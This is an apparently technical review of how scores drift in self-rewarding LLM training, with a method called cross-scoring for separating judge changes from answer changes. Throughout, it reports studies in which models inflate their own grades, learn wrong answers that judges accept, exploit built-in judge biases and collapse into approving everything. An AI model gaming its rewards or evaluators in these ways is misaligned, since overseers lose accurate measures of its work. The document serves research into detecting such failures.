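Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence on whether training a model only on answers changes how it grades its own answers, in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-32B to answer medical questions from OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark. The grader checks each answer against criteria that physicians wrote for that question, about 11 on average, and the reward is the share of available points the answer earns.

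Ye and colleagues trained the model only on the answers, so any change in its grading was a side effect. They measured how well its verdicts matched those of physicians using macro F1, which gives equal weight to the two possible verdicts. When a separate, fixed copy of the model graded the answers during training, the trained model's agreement with physicians went from 0.670 to 0.675. Its agreement also did not get worse when it graded its own answers throughout training.

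So training a model to answer better does not necessarily damage its judgement. This result may not carry over to CoMAS, whose model has a tenth as many weights and judges whole solutions without an expert's list of criteria. CoMAS also trains on the scoring outputs. A stable agreement score does not rule out a change in strictness, because a grader can make fewer lenient errors and more strict ones with the same total agreement.

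A judge that gets better can also look stricter. Before training, Ye and colleagues had three graders score Qwen3-32B on the hardest part of HealthBench:

| Grader | Agreement with physicians | Score given to Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.670 | 0.288 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | 0.147 |

The graders that agreed more with physicians gave lower scores, and Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to errors by the weaker graders. If training gave a self-judge some of the stronger graders' skill, its rewards would fall because it was grading more accurately.

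This benign explanation has little support in CoMAS. The version without critiques did slightly worse on benchmarks after training, so there is no sign that it had learned to recognize errors. Solving and judging are different skills, though, and one could improve without the other. In the complete system, for example, problem-solving accuracy rose, but discrimination did not improve after step 10.

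### Worse answers under an unchanged judge

Rewards can fall quickly even when the judge stays the same. In an early configuration of the system that Tam and colleagues built, the model in training wrote tools, each consisting of Python code and a description of how other models should call it. A fixed Qwen3-30B model judged the quality of each tool. The mean reward it gave dropped from 0.722 to 0.453 between steps 5 and 7.

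The tools had changed, because the model had begun to write descriptions that named functions missing from the code or listed the wrong inputs. The share of malformed tools rose from 2.6% at step 5 to 23.9% at step 6 and 28.6% at step 7. If the mean score counts each malformed tool as 0, the well-formed tools averaged 0.74 at both step 5 and step 6, so malformed tools explain all of the drop between those steps. At step 7 the well-formed tools averaged 0.63, so something else had changed as well.

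Another evaluator in the same run did share weights with the model in training, but only through occasional copies. It tried to answer test questions with each tool, and the tool's reward was the share it answered correctly. After step 5 the program copied the newly trained weights into the evaluator, and at the next step the mean reward dropped from 0.662 to 0.500. About nine tenths of the drop came from malformed tools, which automatically received 0. On well-formed tools, the evaluator still answered 5.26 of 8 questions correctly, compared with 5.44 before. The reward curve alone would not distinguish an increase in malformed tools from an effect of the new weights.

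This evaluator used the tools but did not rate them, so its stability is weak evidence of how strict a self-judge would become. The example does show that a reward can drop immediately after a change in the scoring model even when that change caused almost none of the drop.

In CoMAS, a loss of accuracy alone could hardly have produced a large fall. For a judge whose true-positive and false-positive rates stay fixed, the change in the pass rate is

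change in pass rate = discrimination × change in accuracy

The less a judge discriminates between correct and incorrect answers, the less a fall in accuracy lowers its pass rate. Zhou's self-judge had a discrimination of 0.31 before training, and at that level accuracy would have to fall by 32 points to lower the pass rate by 10. With a discrimination of about 0.05, as in the complete CoMAS, even a drop in accuracy from 45% to zero would lower the pass rate by only about 2 points.

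An unchanged judge could still have reacted to something other than correctness. The solutions may have become longer, less tidy or harder to follow, a milder form of what happened to the malformed tools. The published results for the version without critiques do not show whether this happened.

### Rewards for finding faults

A model can learn to reject correct work even if it is never rewarded for doing so. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) demonstrated this with two small models that inspect Python functions. Half of the functions were correct and half contained a planted bug. A model always received a fixed reward b for calling a function correct. If it called the function buggy, it had to supply an input on which the function fails, and it received a larger reward r if a program confirmed the failure. Correct functions have no such input, so calling one buggy was never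 rewarded.

The ratio pr/b compares the two rewards, where p is the share of the model's proposed inputs that prove a bug before training. At a ratio of 2, reporting a bug in a faulty function earns twice as much reward on average as calling the function correct. The table gives the share of correct functions that each model called correct.

| Model | Before training | Ratio 2, step 100 | Ratio 3, within 40 steps | Ratio 3, step 100 |
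|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 80% | 79% | 13% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 30% | 52% |

At the higher ratio, the models also became very good at flagging faulty functions. At step 100, the Qwen model caught 93% of them and Phi caught 87%. Reporting only those figures would make the training look successful, but both models called about half of the correct functions buggy.

Bottman and Oblomkov explain the false accusations by the overlap between the two kinds of function. An update that makes the model more likely to call faulty code buggy also makes it more likely to call correct code buggy. Updates on correct code push the other way. To a first approximation, false accusations become more common when

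$$s'\, W_t\, (\tilde{p}\, r - b) > W_o\, c$$

The left side is the push from faulty functions. W_t measures how many of them still receive both verdicts from the model, p̃ is the success rate of the model's proposed inputs on those functions, and s′ is the share of the push that carries over to correct functions. On the right side, W_o measures how many correct functions still receive both verdicts, and c is what the model loses by calling one of them buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov used measurements from before training to predict that the two sides would be equal at a ratio of about 2.2, which is consistent with the results at 2 and 3. Each of these runs used only one random seed, so the exact percentages may not repeat.

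Removing the correct functions from training had an even stronger effect. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model flagged 92% of faulty functions after ten steps. By step 30, the share of correct functions it judged correct had fallen to zero, from 80% before training, because nothing in its training data penalized flagging a correct function.

Training a model to imitate examples can also make it too strict. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned from examples of false mathematical statements and their counterexamples. Before this training, the model mostly declined to say whether a true theorem was true. After training on counterexamples alone, it called 70% of true theorems false. Further training that rewarded verified outcomes corrected this, and the model then recognized true theorems more often than it had originally.

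These results do not explain the falling curve in the version of CoMAS without critiques, because under the standard rule a scoring agent gained nothing by finding a fault. They may be relevant to the complete system, in which a critique earns a higher reward when the solution gets a lower score. Training an agent to find faults could make it harsher as a judge, since both roles use the same weights. The critiques could also become more persuasive, which would lower the scores even if the judge did not change. Both explanations are inferences, but they would account for the fall in recall after step 10.

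Chen and colleagues' setup has a comparable incentive, but it applies to writing questions. Their model gets a higher reward for a question when its own answers to that question score badly. The model can increase this reward by writing harder questions, so scores in this setup may fall without any change in the judge.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

Four changes to the version of CoMAS without critiques would distinguish the explanations, because each implies a different pattern of results. The table assumes that scoring outputs earn only the format reward. If they share the solution's reward instead, the predictions for the two reward-based explanations no longer hold, so anyone repeating the experiment first has to check in the code which reward scoring outputs earn.

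| Change to the system | If agents copy the example | If averaging penalizes verdicts | If solving has side effects | If solutions get worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a frozen copy of the starting model | Fall stops | Fall stops | Fall stops | Fall continues |
| Do not train on scoring outputs | Fall stops | Fall stops | Fall continues | Fall continues |
| Compare scoring outputs only with one another | Fall continues | Fall stops | Fall continues | Fall continues |
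| Change the example score from 1 to 3 | Scores rise | Fall continues | Fall continues | Fall continues |

Scoring with a frozen copy of the judge tests whether changes in its weights are causing the rewards to fall. The copy should keep the original prompt and sampling settings, while the other agents train as before. If the rewards still fall, the solutions must have changed in a way that the original judge scores lower. If they stop falling, changes in the judge's weights contributed to the fall, but the result does not show which kind of training caused those changes.

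An experiment that leaves scoring outputs out of training should still include their rewards when computing the mean and standard deviation. Otherwise, it also changes how the agents learn to solve problems. In the earlier example, the mean is 0.4 with scoring outputs and 0.8 without them. A solution with a reward of 0.5 would go from above the mean to below it, and training would begin to discourage it.

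For this test, the scoring outputs should have their own mean but keep the shared standard deviation. Dividing by their own standard deviation, as in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, would both remove the constant penalty and magnify rare format errors, so a change in the result could come from either.

Changing the example in the prompt to one with a score of 3 will probably raise the scores before any training, because models tend to follow examples. The useful comparison is therefore how the scores change during training, rather than how high they are. A further run with one example for each score would show whether the drift disappears when the prompt favours none of them. If the original prompt for this version contained no example, copying is already ruled out as a cause.

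More than one cause may contribute, in which case a change that addresses only one would slow the fall in scores without stopping it. Detecting this requires several runs of each version, because small random differences can decide the outcome. On a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov ran the same setting with two seeds. The runs looked alike for 30 steps, but then the model in one run recovered its ability to report the inconvenient verdict, while the model in the other did not.

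The compute required is moderate for a model of this size. Xue and colleagues report 12.1 hours and 240 GB of memory for a run with two agents. Running the original version and each of the four changes three times would take about 180 hours, or seven and a half days if done one after another.

The complete system needs two further tests, because critiques may cause strictness there. The first would stop training on critiques but keep their rewards in the average. If recall no longer fell after step 10, learning to criticize was probably responsible. In the second, a frozen copy of the starting model would write the critiques that the judge reads, while the agents continued to write and train on their own critiques. If recall still fell, more persuasive critiques could not be the reason, so the judge or the solutions must have changed.

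## Why scores inflate

Scores can rise without the answers improving in two ways. The judge can become more lenient and give the same answer a higher score than before. Or the judge can stay the same while the model learns to write wrong answers that this judge accepts. Only the first is judge drift, but both produce the same reward curve.

### A grade that sets its own reward

The incentive for leniency is simplest in Africa and Ting's setup, where a model grades its own answer from 0 to 1 and receives that grade as its reward. They prove that the model's best strategy is to give itself the top grade in every round.

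Suppose honest grading earns at most r per round on average, where r is below 1 because the model makes mistakes. Let γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, be the weight of a reward that arrives one round later. A grade of 1 in every round earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the most any strategy can earn. One honest grade followed by the best possible play earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

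$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r > 0$$

If honest grades average at most 0.6, each round of honest grading earns the model at least 0.4 less than giving every answer a 1. The proof identifies the best strategy but does not show that training will find it or predict what happens to the answers. Once the model gives every answer a 1, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward, so training no longer favours accuracy.

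Africa and Ting tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two open models with about 8 and 7 billion weights. The three tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward |
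|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external measure of correctness |
| Honest | Yes | The same external measure |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. Its accuracy in the Control condition was about 0.20, so self-grading coincided with worse summaries as well as higher grades. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75, which shows that a model can inflate its grades without abandoning the task.

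In the Honest condition, average grades on film reviews and arithmetic were close to or below true accuracy. In the Selfgrade condition, grades on film reviews exceeded accuracy by about 0.20.

Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was smaller on film reviews than on summaries because the task is less ambiguous. But a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can exceed its accuracy by at most 0.20, even if it gives itself a score of 1 every time. A small excess on an easy task may therefore simply reflect limited room for inflation rather than a weaker incentive to inflate.

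### Shared weights and always-yes collapse

Most self-judging systems prompt the same weights twice, once to answer and once to judge, instead of letting the model write its reward next to its answer. In Soft-SVeRL, the judge gives a yes or no verdict on each item of a checklist for the task, and the reward depends on the share of items that pass. Dash and colleagues call it "always-yes collapse" when the judge approves nearly every item of every answer.

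A simplified case with one verdict per answer shows why shared weights make this possible. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and p(y) the probability that the judge accepts it. The expected reward is the sum of π(y)p(y) over all answers. If both probabilities depend on the same weights, the direction in which the reward rises fastest has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \pi(y) + \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla p(y)$$

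The sum containing ∇π shifts the model towards answers that the judge already accepts. The sum containing ∇p makes the judge more likely to accept answers that the model already writes. This second sum is zero when the judge has separate, fixed weights, and training includes it only if the verdict's tokens also receive the reward.

Leniency can raise the reward more than better answers do. In the earlier table of 100 answers, 40% are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If the model's accuracy rises by 10 points, the pass rate rises by 6. If the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers both rise by 10 points instead, the pass rate rises by 10. Once the judge accepts nearly all correct answers, the extra answers it accepts by becoming more lenient are mostly wrong, and discrimination falls. At a discrimination of 0.20, a 10-point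 gain in accuracy raises the pass rate by only 2 points, so the incentive to improve the answers shrinks as the judge becomes more lenient.

Dash and colleagues add that a self-judge starts with the same tendencies as the model it judges. The mistakes the model is most likely to make may also be the ones it rates as most plausible. A judge can therefore assess other models' answers well and still accept too many of its own.

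In one experiment, Command R7B, a Cohere model with about 7 billion weights, judged its own answers. Its performance was measured on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Without safeguards, the share of instructions it followed fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. In another experiment, a fixed copy of the starting model judged the answers, and the score was almost unchanged after 200 steps, at 73.8%.

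The comparison suggests that the starting model was too weak a judge to produce any improvement, and that letting it change during training caused the drop in task performance. The comparison is loose because the runs differ in length and perhaps in other settings. Dash and colleagues call the drop "consistent with always-yes collapse". Their caution is warranted, since a fall in task performance does not show how many verdicts were yes. Training with a self-judge and several safeguards raised the IFEval score to 77.0% in 100 steps.

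In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) studied a changing judge in a system small enough to calculate the true quality of every possible output. The system uses two small networks instead of language models. One writes any of 4,096 possible four-symbol sequences, and the other scores them while continuing to train on the writer's output. The true quality rose once and then levelled off, while the judge's scores kept rising.

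By the end, the changing judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.45 with the true ranking, compared with 0.72 for a frozen judge. Average quality was still nearly the same, at 1.59 with the changing judge and 1.61 with the frozen one. In this toy system, drift made the scores misleading but was probably not the main reason quality stopped improving.

### Wrong answers that an unchanged judge accepts

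In Zhou's experiment, Qwen3-4B judged its own answers, and the pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. Most of the rise did not require the judge to change. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 mathematics questions and judged them. The program then paired an accepted answer with a rejected one and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other. Because the pairs contained only answers, the training never directly rewarded a lenient verdict. A hidden answer key was used only to measure accuracy.

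At the start, 21% of the answers to the test questions were correct, and the judge accepted 96% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. About 72% of accepted answers were therefore wrong, as were 97% of rejected answers. If the program had paired accepted and rejected answers at random, about 70% of the pairs would have contained two wrong answers, and such pairs can teach the model only which kind of wrong answer the judge accepts. The exact share will differ because real pairs come from the same question.

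To check whether the answers had changed, Zhou used the untrained version of each judge to score wrong answers from before and after the first round of training. The accuracy figures in the table come from the same 128 test questions, before and after training.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31% → 30% | 65% | 89% |
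| Qwen3-8B | 32% → 33% | 44% | 93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% → 39% | 60% | 89% |

The judge's weights did not change between the two measurements, so the increase must come from changes in the answers. Zhou describes the newly accepted wrong answers as shorter on average and cleanly structured, but with incorrect arithmetic. The 8B judge was the strictest of the three at the start and accepted the most wrong answers afterwards, so being moderately strict at the start does not guarantee that a judge will keep rejecting wrong answers.

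Zhou also ran a control that chose the preferred answer in each pair by matching against the answer key instead of using the judge's verdict. Training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat. Training on exact matches changed the judge–truth gap by less than one point and raised accuracy by 3 points. DPO alone therefore did not cause the inflation. The small gain in accuracy also shows that the model had little to learn from even a perfect reward in this setting.

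### Other judges and other tasks

If the model had found a quirk of one judge, a different judge should have rejected its new answers. Zhou had four other judges score Qwen3-4B's answers. The table also includes a panel that accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept it. The shares of correct answers accepted were calculated from Zhou's figures for wrong answers and discrimination.

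| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 95% → 94% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 95% → 93% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B, from Google | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
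| Unanimous panel | 44% → 55% | 75% → 64% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training. According to Zhou, a judge without an answer key assesses how plausible an answer looks, and different models rate similar answers as plausible. Llama fits this explanation less well than the others. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by only 9 points, and about half of its decline in telling correct answers from wrong ones came from rejecting more correct answers. These figures come from the training run with the mildest effect of the three. Averaged over all three runs, the unanimous panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

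Selection can have the same effect without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, judge them, and keep one that it rated highly. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the judge–truth gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Choosing among more candidates gave the judge more chances to approve a wrong program.

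Scores did not inflate in every run. When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three runs and fell slightly in two others. Accuracy stayed near 24% in all five. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, where the judge had accepted only 13% of the model's wrong answers before training. Training can reinforce a wrong answer only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it, so a very strict judge leaves fewer wrong answers to reinforce.

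### The room left by accuracy

The judge–truth gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, which is one minus accuracy. Zhou compared this limit with the gap observed after training in four settings:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
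| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, varied school mathematics, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

The limit follows from arithmetic, so staying within it is not evidence of a judge's quality. It also restricts only the gap, which can be small even when the judge misses most errors. With reasoning allowed, the gap was less than 0.09, but the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because accuracy was high, these mistakes were a small share of the total. A limit calculated from the starting accuracy becomes too low if accuracy falls during training, as it did in the Soft-SVeRL run without safeguards.

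The largest gaps come from an artificial setting that few developers would use for training. To lower the model's accuracy on a fixed task in school mathematics, Zhou switched off its reasoning mode and made it return a short structured answer. The 4B model got 20% of the questions right in this format, compared with 93% when it solved them independently with enough space to work through them.

Accuracy can also be low without such restrictions. On the coding problems, Qwen3-1.7B reasoned freely and solved about 30%, and the gap was already 0.275 before any training. Difficult material alone is not enough to produce a large gap. On the two hardest levels of a competition mathematics set, Qwen3-4B solved 64% with reasoning, and the gap was 0.086. A developer should therefore be most concerned about tasks that the model in training often gets wrong, regardless of how difficult those tasks are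 considered to be.

### Errors among newly earned points

Many judges score open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the need for urgent care". In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions using judges of different strengths. They then compared each training judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three frontier judges from different model families.

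Gupta and Joshi report that, under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited by the panel's standard grew from 39% to 65% during training. Because the genuine share fell from 61% to 35%, counting all the new credit as progress would overstate the genuine gains by a factor of 1.6 at first and 2.9 later.

On a fixed set of medical answers, the same judge wrongly accepted only 10.3% of unmet criteria. This is compatible with the growing share because the error rate covers all unmet criteria, while the share covers only criteria on which the score had improved. Training selects for whatever raises the score, so once the easy genuine improvements are used up, the judge's mistakes may account for more of the remaining gains. This explanation is an inference, but it shows why a low error rate before training offers limited reassurance.

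The share of wrong credits did not grow in this way under a strong judge, but judges working without a rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A judge that applies every criterion correctly will still give inflated scores if the criteria reward adding content and rarely penalize errors or padding. The panel also consists of language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that it may share some of the training judges' errors.

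Models exploit some of a judge's weaknesses sooner than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues built known biases into judges and trained models against them. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the models began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Scores may therefore still inflate later in a run that looks sound after 100 steps.

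### Rewards that follow the model's confidence

Some self-rewarding systems replace the judge's verdict with a vote. The model answers a question many times, and the answers that match the majority earn the reward. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; International Conference on Machine Learning 2026) shows how such a system can reinforce its own mistakes.

Suppose that 7 of 16 answers to a question are "12", which is wrong, 5 are "15", which is right, and the other 4 all differ. Each "12" earns 1 because it is the most common answer, and the rest earn 0, so training makes "12" more likely. If 10 of the next 16 answers are "12" and only 3 are "15", the mean reward has risen from 0.44 to 0.63 while accuracy has fallen from 0.31 to 0.19. If the most common answer had been right, the same process would have raised accuracy.

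A gentler rule rewards each answer with the share of answers that agree with it, so no judge writes a verdict. The wrong answer "12" earns 0.44 the first time and 0.63 the second because the model has become more confident in it, which amounts to judge drift.

Tan and colleagues measure three properties of such rewards. One is the average distance between the reward given and the correct reward. Another is how closely the reward follows the model's own vote, and for both voting rules just described the match is perfect by construction. The third shows the direction of the errors:

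$$\text{skew} = \frac{\text{reward wrongly withheld}}{\text{reward wrongly given}} - \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 - \text{accuracy}}$$

If a reward makes mistakes equally often on correct and wrong answers, the two fractions are equal and the skew is zero. In the earlier table of 100 answers, the judge at the start rejected 8 correct answers and accepted 12 wrong ones, which gives 8/12 − 40/60 = 0. The more lenient judge rejected 2 and accepted 45, for a skew of −0.62. The judge that had become stricter on both correct and wrong answers rejected 20 and accepted 3, for a skew of +6.0. Negative values indicate inflation, but the scale is lopsided, so their size cannot be compared with that of positive values.

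To separate the effect of the direction of reward errors from that of their amount, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on artificial arithmetic problems and inserted errors into otherwise correct rewards. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers hurt final performance more than withholding reward from correct ones. An undeserved reward pushes the model towards a mistake instead of just weakening the push towards a correct answer, as a withheld reward does. In real self-rewarding runs on the same problems, errors accumulated and shifted towards undeserved reward.

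They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on competition problems. Its average score on six benchmarks was 25.7% before training. Training with an answer key raised it to 38.9%, and training with majority voting raised it to 33.0%. Training with a language-model judge, which Tan and colleagues class as a self-rewarding method, lowered it to 13.4%. Gupta and Joshi warn that the model had probably already seen some of the benchmark problems, which casts doubt on the gains but would not explain why training with the judge roughly halved the score.

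Majority voting improved the model even though it matched the model's own confidence perfectly, so this match is not harmful in itself, but it does harm on questions where the majority is wrong. The judge's rewards followed the model's confidence less closely overall, but could still follow it closely on wrong answers. Tan and colleagues mostly analyze votes, so their analysis explains the judge's failure less fully.

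A reward that helps at first can also become less accurate over time. Gupta and Joshi cite a majority-vote run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in roughly 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising.

### Incentives towards high and low scores

Whether training pushes verdicts up or down depends largely on what earns the judging output its reward:

| What the judging output earns a reward for | Example | Direct effect on scores |
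|---|---|---|
| A high grade | The Selfgrade condition of Africa and Ting | Up |
| Agreement with other judges | CoMAS without its scoring step | Towards the verdict that is already more common |
| A readable format | The complete CoMAS and *Multi-Agent Evolve* | None on average, apart from any copying of example scores |
| A proven fault | The bug-finding models of Bottman and Oblomkov | Down, if the reward for faults is large enough |
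| A match with a label | Soft-SVeRL with safeguards | Towards the labels |

Every loop has an incentive towards higher scores, because the model that writes the answers is trained to raise its scores. Its answers adapt to the judge even if the judge isn't rewarded for its verdicts. An incentive to find faults has to be added deliberately, for example by rewarding a critic when a solution scores badly.

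This adaptation also makes an overly strict judge harder to detect. When a judge wrongly rejects one kind of correct answer, training makes that kind rarer, and the rejections disappear from the reward curve. Gupta and Joshi describe models that began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. In the table of 100 answers, the overly strict judge accepted 20 of the 40 correct answers and 3 of the 60 wrong ones. If the model learned to write all its correct answers in the style of the accepted 20, the pass rate would rise from 0.23 to 0.43 without any change in the judge or in the model's accuracy.

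Scores therefore normally rise during training, whether because the answers improve, because they adapt to the judge's mistakes, or because the judge becomes more lenient. A long decline, like the one in CoMAS without critiques, is less common. Whatever caused it had to outweigh the solvers' training towards higher scores.

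## Telling a changed judge from changed answers

At the start of a reward curve, the early judge scores early answers, and at the end, the late judge scores late ones. To find out whether the judge or the answers moved the scores, a developer can have both judges score both sets of answers. This procedure, called cross-scoring, needs saved checkpoints and some extra judging but no further training.

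### Cross-scoring step by step

1. Save the model's weights at the start of training and at regular intervals, together with the judge's prompt, sampling settings and parsing rule. If the judge shares its weights with the model, each checkpoint contains both.
2. Set aside questions that never appear in training and whose answers a program or a person can check.
3. Have the starting model answer these questions, and label each answer as correct or wrong. These answers form the probe set. Later, have the trained model answer the same questions under the same settings, and label those answers too.
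4. Have the old judge and the new judge score both sets of answers. Run at least one judge twice on the same answers to see how much its scores vary by chance.
5. Divide the total change in the pass rate between the judge and the answers.

Each stored score should also include a timestamp and the judge version. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a judge that labelled 31,980 citations as real, fabricated or unverifiable. The share labelled real was 46.4% over the first 16,500 citations and 37.1% over the next 7,500. The records had no timestamps, so the analysis relied on their order in the output file. The paper attributes the drop to the judge because the mix of citations had stayed the same. Developers of reward loops can't use that argument, since training changes the answers at every step.

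The repeat run in step 4 matters because a judge can score the same answers differently the second time. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score a fixed pool of research proposals. They used Kendall's τ to measure agreement between rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. When the same version scored the pool twice, τ was between 0.68 and 0.82, except for one version at 0.34. Between old and new versions, τ was 0.61, 0.51 and 0.18 for the three models. Without the repeat runs, all of the disagreement between versions would have looked like an effect of the new weights.

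### Dividing a fall of 0.30

Suppose the reward curve falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and cross-scoring gives these invented pass rates:

| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| New judge | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The reward curve shows only the 0.80 and the 0.50. The other two figures offer two routes between them. Changing the judge first lowers the pass rate from 0.80 to 0.55, and changing the answers then lowers it to 0.50, so the judge accounts for 0.25 and the answers for 0.05. Changing the answers first gives 0.02 to the answers and 0.28 to the judge. Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution is to average them:

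$$\text{judge's part} = \frac{(0.80 - 0.55) + (0.78 - 0.50)}{2} = 0.265$$

$$\text{answers' part} = \frac{(0.80 - 0.78) + (0.55 - 0.50)}{2} = 0.035$$

The two parts add up to the full 0.30. Averaging the two orders is a convention, so a report should give all four pass rates. If the two orders gave very different results, the average would hide that the gap between the judges depends on which answers they score.

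The judge's part of the change is also easier to measure, because both judges score the same answers. With 400 answers in each set, the difference of 0.25 between the judges on the old answers is more than six standard errors from zero, no matter how much their verdicts overlap. The old judge's difference of 0.02 between the two sets has a standard error of about 0.03 if the sets are independent samples. A reader could conclude from these figures that the judge had changed, but not whether the answers had. If the set contains several answers to each question, the error estimate should treat each question as one unit, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

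Cross-scoring is worth doing even when the curve is flat. If a stricter judge lowers the pass rate by 0.20 and better answers raise it by 0.20, the curve doesn't move.

An average can also hide changes to individual scores. In one test, Li kept the same judge model but gave it a stricter prompt. Its mean correctness score fell by only 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale, but the old and new scores matched exactly on 55% of the answers. Zhang and Yang therefore separate an equal shift in all scores from a change in the order of the answers. An equal shift largely cancels out in training but a change in order does not, so a developer should also count how often the two judges disagree about which of two answers to the same question is better.

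### From the pass rate to the judge's errors

Cross-scoring shows how much of a fall came from the judge, but the correctness labels are needed to tell whether the judge got worse. Among N answers, let a be the share that are correct. The judge accepts a × N × true-positive rate of the correct answers and (1 − a) × N × false-positive rate of the wrong ones. Adding these and dividing by N gives the pass-rate identity introduced earlier:

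pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Different judges can therefore have the same pass rate. Suppose half of the old answers in the example are correct. The old judge's 0.80 and the new judge's 0.55 could then arise as follows:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Pass rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 95% | 65% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
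| New judge, if it has improved | 90% | 20% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| New judge, if it has got worse | 60% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Both versions of the new judge are stricter by 0.25. The improved one more than doubles the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers, while the worse one cuts it to a third.

The pass rates on the new answers give a weak clue, because a fall in accuracy lowers the pass rate more when the judge discriminates well. If each judge accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rates in both sets, a fall in accuracy from 50% to 43% would lower the old judge's pass rate to 0.78 and the improved judge's to 0.50, which matches the table. The worse judge's pass rate would fall only to 0.54, unless something other than correctness also made it reject more answers. But with a few hundred answers, chance could easily produce a difference this small, so labels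 are much more reliable.

Zhang and Yang found a case in which the stricter judge was also better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. On 48 selected proposals, Gemma 4 gave scores 0.30 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3, yet their measure of this separation rose from 1.00 to 3.92. A single figure for strictness would not show how the change varied with proposal quality. In the wider pool, Gemma 4 scored the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and the third they rated highest 0.43 standard deviations higher.

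The identity also divides a change in the pass rate into three parts. With Δ for a change and a bar for the average of the old and new values,

$$\Delta\,\text{pass rate} = \overline{D}\,\Delta a + \overline{a}\,\Delta \text{TPR} + (1-\overline{a})\,\Delta \text{FPR}$$

where D is discrimination, and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. The last two parts need not come from the judge. A frozen judge's false-positive rate rises when the model learns to write more convincing mistakes, as in Zhou's experiment. Attributing a change in error rates to the judge therefore requires comparing both judges on the same labelled answers.

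### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates a judge's sensitivity (how well it tells correct answers from wrong ones) from its criterion (how readily it accepts an answer). The theory was developed for people detecting faint signals. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) applied a version of it to human markers whose standards drift.

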